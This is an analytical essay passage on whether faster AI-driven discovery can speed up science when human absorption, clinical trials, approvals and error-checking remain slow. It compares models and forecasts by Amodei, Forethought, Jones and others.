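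Self-reports also can't show that AI caused the backlogs or that the backlogs do harm. If a scientist can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number of new ideas from ten to fifteen, the backlog will grow by five a month. The scientist will still discover more if they can pick the best ten of the fifteen and those are better than the old ten. A survey about backlogs does not measure how well scientists can pick the best ideas.

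### What robots can speed up

Robots can work through a backlog by running more experiments at once. One laboratory working at the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days would take about 311 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, but a hundred would need only about three. Robots also record their failures, which chemists seldom publish. The A-Lab identified 88 reactions between pairs of substances in its own experiments, and for some targets it used them to rule out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes without trying them.

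Adding robots does not speed up any single reaction. The A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and slow reactions accounted for 11 of its 17 failures. People obtained two more of the targets by grinding up some of the failed products and heating them again at higher temperatures. Earlier automated laboratories have also been limited by their narrow scope, incompatible equipment and dependence on human-written rules, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026).

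Difficulty in interpreting results can also cause delays. In two of the Florida group's samples, the iron and cobalt atoms might have been ordered or mixed. The two elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the lines that would reveal ordering would be at most 0.04 per cent as strong as the strongest line. Repeating the same measurement would not show which arrangement was present, but another technique, such as neutron scattering, might.

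Clinical trials are the hardest tests to speed up. Adding hospitals can make it faster to recruit 320 patients, but the last patient still has to take the drug for 52 weeks. A blood test that reliably predicted lung function a year ahead could shorten later trials, but researchers would first need long trials to validate it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests in general as slow, costly and only partly informative. In September 2026, Samuel Rodriques of the research company Edison Scientific published twelve "Millennium Problems" for biology, choosing only problems whose answers an ordinary laboratory could check within days or weeks (Torres, 2026, *No. 027*). That should make progress easier to see, but it excludes questions whose answers take years to check.

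### Untested or premature?

GNoME's crystals are untested predictions rather than premature discoveries. Chemists understand the predictions, how they follow from accepted physics, and which experiment would test them. More laboratory synthesis would help supply the missing evidence. Avery already had evidence in 1944 that DNA carries genes, but most geneticists could not see how a molecule they believed to be so simple could do this. More experiments like his would have done little to persuade them, because his discovery was premature and needed a different result to connect it to what they already accepted.

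Crystallography has an example of the second kind. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which is impossible for a crystal whose structure repeats regularly. Bisht and colleagues recall that other scientists were hostile for several years. Crystallographers could not explain the pattern until theorists showed that atoms can be ordered without repeating. Many had dismissed it as an error, and Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have done the same.

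Torres describes a recent case in which about 950 copies of Anthropic's Claude searched a sequence database for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system, with repeats like those of CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then studied its biochemistry, so it is more than a prediction, but they do not yet know what it does. The function of CRISPR's own repeats was also unknown when Japanese researchers reported them in 1987. Their role in defending bacteria against viruses became clear only about twenty years later, after biologists noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched viral DNA. Biologists studying the new system already know to look for such matches.

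## Whether absorption limits how fast AI can advance science

AI can shorten the time needed to make a discovery much more easily than the time people need to absorb one. This difference matters little if researchers can make the next discovery while others are still absorbing the last. But if people have to absorb each discovery before anyone can make the next, making discoveries faster will speed up science very little on its own.

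### A chain of discoveries

Suppose that a field advances through a chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before. Each takes $g$ years to make and $a$ years to absorb. If AI makes discoveries $s$ times faster and absorption takes as long as before, the field speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{g+a}{g/s+a}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each discovery takes four years to make and another six to absorb before the next can build on it. If AI made discoveries ten times faster but absorption took just as long, each cycle would fall from ten years to 6.4, and the field would move about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI made discoveries instantly, each cycle would still take six years, so the field could move at most about 1.67 times faster.

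The result is very different if most links no longer have to wait for absorption.

| Case | Years for ten discoveries | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old speed, every result absorbed before the next | 100 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster, every result absorbed | 64 | 1.6 |
| Old speed, only one result in ten absorbed | 46 | 2.2 |
| Discovery ten times faster, only one result in ten absorbed | 10 | 10 |

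Speeding up discovery or skipping most of the waits helps only a little if done alone. Doing both makes the field ten times faster, because each removes the delay that would limit the other's benefit.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies this to a biomedical project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5 per cent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 per cent.

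The chain model is too pessimistic if $a$ stands for the whole absorption lag, because the next discovery needs only one person who believes the last result and can use it. Chargaff changed his research after reading Avery's paper, years before most geneticists accepted that genes are made of DNA. Number theorists have likewise built on the Riemann hypothesis, although it is still unproved. The relevant delay is therefore the time until a person or machine that can use the result picks it up.

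### Queues and serial bottlenecks

Absorption can also be slow simply because there is too much to read. OpenAI published results on 372 problems in October 2026. If a team of specialists needed two months to digest each one, ten teams would take more than six years to get through them all. With 372 teams it would take two months, and a thousand teams would be no faster. More teams can shorten the queue, but not the two months that each result needs.

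A long queue need not slow science, because readers can choose what to read first. If mathematicians could pick out the twelve most important results, ten teams would finish those in four months, and the other 360 could wait. Choosing well is harder when the results are unfamiliar and poorly written up.

Teams can sometimes check results in parallel even when one depends on another. Three teams could each take one of the October paper on polynomial equations and the two new results it relies on, and check it assuming the theorems in the other papers are correct. Understanding is harder to divide, since someone who wants to extend the argument may need to follow all three.

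The number of teams is also hard to increase, because it takes years to train a specialist. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval in mathematics to affect graduate students most. The number of teams may even fall if fewer students enter the field because AI has solved the problems they would have worked on, which would leave fewer people to digest the solutions.

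### Could AI slow science?

*Could AI slow science?*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that science already produces papers faster than it can use them. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress has been constant or has slowed. They compare using AI to speed up production with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. In science, part of the delay comes from readers' limited attention, which Chu and Evans blamed for the slow turnover of ideas in large fields.

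Scientists have a career incentive to publish more, which makes the absorption problem worse. Universities judge researchers by their papers and grants because progress is hard to measure, so a scientist can gain from publishing twice as much even if nobody has time to read the extra papers. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* reports that scientists who use AI write more papers, get more citations and win promotion sooner on average, although AI may not be the cause.

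The evidence that progress has slowed is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Some of it comes from the disruption index, which may mostly reflect citation habits, and some from the growing delay before Nobel Prizes, which a backlog of deserving discoveries could explain. Better evidence comes from a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s and the 1980s to be about equally important, even though research had grown enormously in between. But this may be because discoveries have become harder to make, an explanation Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight because new fields keep opening up. If it is right, the growing number of papers did not cause the slowdown, and a technology that makes many more attempts at discovery should help.

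Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence a story told by the mathematician William Thurston. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and he quickly proved many of the main theorems about them. Other mathematicians then advised students to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought that plenty of good questions remained, and that important work in neighbouring areas would have gone much faster if people had stayed. Narayanan and Kapoor think people left because Thurston's write-ups were hard to follow and because mathematicians, who get credit for proving theorems, had little to gain from understanding his.

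AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. But Thurston's field stalled partly because, without graduate students, nobody was left to take up the remaining questions. An AI system can keep working on a subject after people leave it.

A reader on the forum that reposted the essay objected that it discusses AI like that of July 2025, while the optimistic forecasts are about very different future systems. The objection is fair for the parts about careless programming and bad statistics, since later systems may make fewer such mistakes. It weakens the argument about attention less, because better AI does not give people more hours to read, although it might explain a result well enough for them to understand it sooner.

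### Results nobody can read

AI may also need people to absorb new results because it learns from what they have absorbed. Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on training on theories that mathematicians have spent centuries rebuilding and organizing. If new results accumulate without being reworked in this way, later models may have worse training data.

The Riemann proof suggests that slow absorption limits AI less than one might expect. Claude built the tools that the argument needed and later helped to shorten the code before mathematicians had understood the proof. Inventing a good new concept is probably harder than organising existing ones, and the proof is poor evidence about inventing concepts until people understand its new half.

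In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter, a computational biologist, fears that discoveries people cannot interpret will remain unused in a mass of AI output. To be useful, a discovery has to become a treatment, a material or a policy, and this means passing through laboratories, clinics and regulators that people run.

One of Carter's own examples shows that people can use a discovery without fully understanding it. Millions of people take metformin for diabetes, and doctors have used it for over 70 years, but nobody can completely explain how it works. To prescribe it, doctors needed evidence that it was safe and lowered blood sugar. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI may not work this way. That is true, but regulators would still judge an AI-designed drug mainly by its trials, which people can follow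 even if they can't follow how the AI chose the molecule.

He also describes how chess players trust computer moves they cannot explain. They trust them because the computers keep winning, and a game takes only a few hours. People will probably accept unexplained results wherever they can test them that quickly. Where a test takes years, an explanation is more valuable because it helps people decide which results are worth testing.

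### Machines that do not wait

AI systems have already begun to build on results that people have not absorbed. For example, one of the October papers relies on two others from the same release, so OpenAI's system had used the new theorems before mathematicians outside the company could have read them. A formal proof makes this fairly safe, because the next program needs only a correct statement of the theorem and a certificate that it is true.

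In the laboratory sciences, machines have to pass on more than a statement and a certificate that it is correct. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists what a research system would have to preserve from one cycle to the next, including earlier hypotheses, failed attempts and the reasons for past decisions. It describes this as an open research question that joining research tasks into a pipeline does not solve. If machines shared their papers but not their failed attempts, they would have one of the same weaknesses as human science.

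Faster discovery can also shorten absorption itself. Much of the lag in the historical cases was a wait for a connecting result, which is another discovery. Let $c$ be the years spent waiting for one and $h$ the years that people then need to accept and use the original result. If AI speeds up both kinds of discovery, the formula becomes

$$S=\frac{g+c+h}{(g+c)/s+h}$$

If four of the six years of absorption are spent waiting for a connecting result and two on persuasion, making discoveries ten times faster gives a speed-up of about 3.6 instead of 1.6, and the limit rises to 5. This split is also invented, but not extreme. After Avery's paper, geneticists waited about six years for Chargaff's measurements. Geologists waited about fifty years for Hess's account of the sea floor, then mostly changed their minds within a decade.

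Some connecting results would not come ten times sooner, because they depend on data that someone has to go out and collect. Chargaff needed a new way to measure tiny samples, and an AI might have suggested one within days. But Hess needed surveys of the sea floor. Holmes could not have worked out in 1931, by reasoning alone, what a ship towing a magnetometer would record, although good reasoning might have persuaded someone to send the ship.

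### A century in a decade

According to several well-known forecasts, AI will speed science up about tenfold. In the chain model, a speedup that large is impossible if absorption takes more than a tenth of each cycle, however fast AI becomes. The forecasts can therefore be right only if absorption is very short, most discoveries can do without it, or enough discoveries can proceed side by side.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress in less than a decade is more likely than not. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold.

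Their calculation makes progress depend on research effort and has no stage at which anybody has to accept a result. They discuss slow experiments, drug trials and shortages of equipment, and allow for them by multiplying the research effort required by ten. This tenfold adjustment is the weakest step in the argument, because extra effort can make up for laborious work, but even a million times more thinking can't shorten a fixed wait.

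Forethought has two better answers. First, abundant thinking could reduce how often science has to wait, through better experiments, simulations and the reuse of old data. Second, progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. That may be true of the number of discoveries, but the progress would be much less even than in an ordinary century, since mathematics could advance by a hundred years while medicine advanced by ten.

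MacAskill and Moorhouse treat human slowness as a danger of rapid progress, not as a limit on it. They ask readers to imagine the technological change of the last century happening while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make decisions about new weapons, for instance, with very little time to understand them. This scenario assumes that technology would keep arriving whether or not people had absorbed it.

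Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of a system cleverer than a Nobel laureate, directing experiments as well as analysing data. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times.

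In his forecast, he deals with absorption mostly by assuming that discoveries are independent. If most of them do not depend on each other, laboratories can pursue them in parallel, and even a long lag delays the first benefits without lowering the rate at which later ones arrive. Similarly, a factory with a six-year production line can still make ten times as many cars if it builds ten lines. This is a good answer to the chain model if he is right about how few discoveries form chains.

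Amodei also notes that scientists often delayed discoveries for years by not supporting promising work, such as that of the inventor of mRNA vaccines. He offers this as evidence that more intelligence would help. But people with money and laboratories who turned down one good idea might have turned down another, so these delays support his forecast only if AI can persuade those people or do the work without them.

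For drugs, he expects a delay of about a year from start to finish. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it does not always shorten the trial, as the case of antibiotics for ulcers shows.

### Economists' models

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models how much a few slow tasks would hold research back. He treats research as a large set of tasks, with a parameter for how far progress on one can make up for lack of progress on another. An earlier study he co-wrote found the parameter's value for the typical field. At that value, progress depends on a harmonic mean, which has the same form as Amdahl's law and gives the most weight to the slowest tasks.

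Machines and other non-labour costs take up about a third of research spending. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at all the tasks they do now, and that AI also takes over some human tasks, leaving people with a fraction $\rho$ of them. Progress can then speed up by at most

$$S_{\max}=\frac{1}{\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\rho\right)^2}$$

If people keep all their present tasks, AI can speed up science by a factor of at most 2.25. The limit rises to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and to 225 if it takes over nine tenths. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half, however capable it is. These limits are on the high side because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. If only half of the machines' tasks benefit and people keep all of theirs, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

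The square in the formula comes from two gains. People have fewer tasks left to do, and the money saved on the automated tasks can pay for more people to do the rest. The second gain helps with a queue, such as samples waiting to be prepared, because a laboratory can hire more people to prepare them. It doesn't help with a serial bottleneck such as a 52-week trial, which extra money can't shorten. Jones's limits are therefore too high for research that depends on long waits.

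Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get overall productivity, so a tenfold improvement at one stage would raise output tenfold even if the others stayed the same. They expect human judgement to remain necessary for at least some tasks over the next decade or so. Their diagram ends with a finished piece of research, and the model does not cover what other scientists do with it.

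In both models, an advance joins the stock of knowledge at once, with no delay before researchers can build on it. Jones's framework could include acceptance as one more human task, but his examples do not. Both models could therefore overestimate the gains in fields where this delay exists.

Jones adds that the economy has its own bottlenecks. Fast progress in some areas raises living standards less than it seems to, because people still depend on the areas that improve slowly. He compares this to health, where curing cancer does not save somebody from heart disease. This directly challenges Forethought's use of averages. The gains are similarly modest in a model by Chad Jones and Tonetti, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise. In that model, automation raises output only 4 per cent above its previous path after 20 years, and 19 per cent after 40.

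### Where people have to agree

Some results can't be used until people accept them. Patients must consent to a trial, an ethics board must approve it and a regulator must judge the outcome. Someone must fund it first, and Blekhman puts the time from applying for a grant to receiving the money at 12 to 18 months, if the application succeeds. Approvals for animal experiments and agreements to share data take more months, and revising a paper for peer review can take years.

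Many of these waits could be much shorter. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, which announced a laboratory that can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software that finds suitable patients could also speed up recruitment for clinical trials.

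A programmer who finds a faster method can test it and use it the same day, without having to convince a journal, a regulator or many other people. AI research inside a company works in much the same way. The mathematical results of October 2026 came from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model", and Anthropic used an internal model to find the faster method for 3SUM. The companies were using whatever advances went into these models before most specialists had a chance to examine those advances.

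This makes AI research the field where slow absorption seems least likely to limit progress. Researchers still often wait days for an experiment to finish before they can take the next step, but that is short compared with the years in medicine. Forethought gives roughly even odds that AI systems improving their own software would lead to accelerating progress. Slow acceptance by the wider scientific community would do little to prevent that, since a company can use its methods before outsiders accept them.

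People might want to restore some of the delay deliberately. Developers could insist on understanding what an AI system has changed in its successor before they use the successor. Each successor would then have to wait until people understood the changes, and companies in a race would have a strong incentive to skip this step. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow an intelligence explosion so that decision-makers have time to react, including mandatory tests before release, which they think would probably need international agreement.

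Decisions about how to use science have the same problem. A government can receive a thousand proposals for a new vaccine programme or power station in an afternoon, but it must still find out which ones its citizens will accept. AI advisers could explain the choices faster, but people would still have to reach agreement themselves unless they chose to hand the decision to AI.

### What catches the false results

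Polanyi thought scientists needed to presume that odd results were wrong, because false ones would otherwise overwhelm them. Machines that build on each other's work immediately would skip this check, and an early mistake could spread to everything that depended on it. Leech and colleagues counted about one early withdrawal or repair for every twenty problems in the October release. If each result in a chain of ten had a one in twenty chance of being false, the chance that all ten were true would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. Most of OpenAI's faulty proofs only needed repairs, so fewer than one in twenty of the theorems may have been false, but few people had read the other proofs, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

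Formal proof is a better filter than Polanyi's because it stops false results without also stopping strange ones. A proof checker doesn't take a theorem's plausibility into account. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that mathematics and other formal fields will speed up first for this reason. Even in these fields, most of OpenAI's October results lacked a complete formal proof.

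Experiments are less reliable filters, especially for unlikely claims. Suppose machines propose 100,000 odd hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A test that detects 80 per cent of the true ones and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the false ones would pass 80 true hypotheses and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the apparent discoveries would be real. About 51 true hypotheses and 12 false ones would pass three such tests, but only if the tests erred independently.

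Under Polanyi's presumption, scientists avoid this problem by leaving most odd claims untested, but they miss nearly all of the 100 true ones. Cheap, repeated testing could identify many of them. When tests are expensive, scientists still need some presumption. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes one, suggesting that human experts could weed out weak proposals from AI scientists in the short term.

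AI systems also make mistakes when they interpret their own tests. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for real signals and overrate mediocre results. It recommends checking every stage against the raw data instead of a model's summary of it. A second model can check the first, but it may miss the same errors if it was trained on the same material.

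Some false results will get through any filter, so it helps to know what else depends on them. This is easy in Lean, because the code records which theorems a proof uses. OpenAI released its October papers in a repository with protocols for revisions and citations, which could help readers notice a correction. Laboratory science has no record of dependencies as complete as Lean's. When researchers retract a paper, nobody automatically checks the work that relied on it.

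AI may share Polanyi's presumption against results that contradict accepted science, because it could have learned it from people. Models are trained on accepted science, which is why Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model would also have dismissed Shechtman's crystals. Human scientists disagree with each other, so Lederberg built on Avery's result even though Mirsky doubted it, but a thousand copies of one model might all have doubted it.
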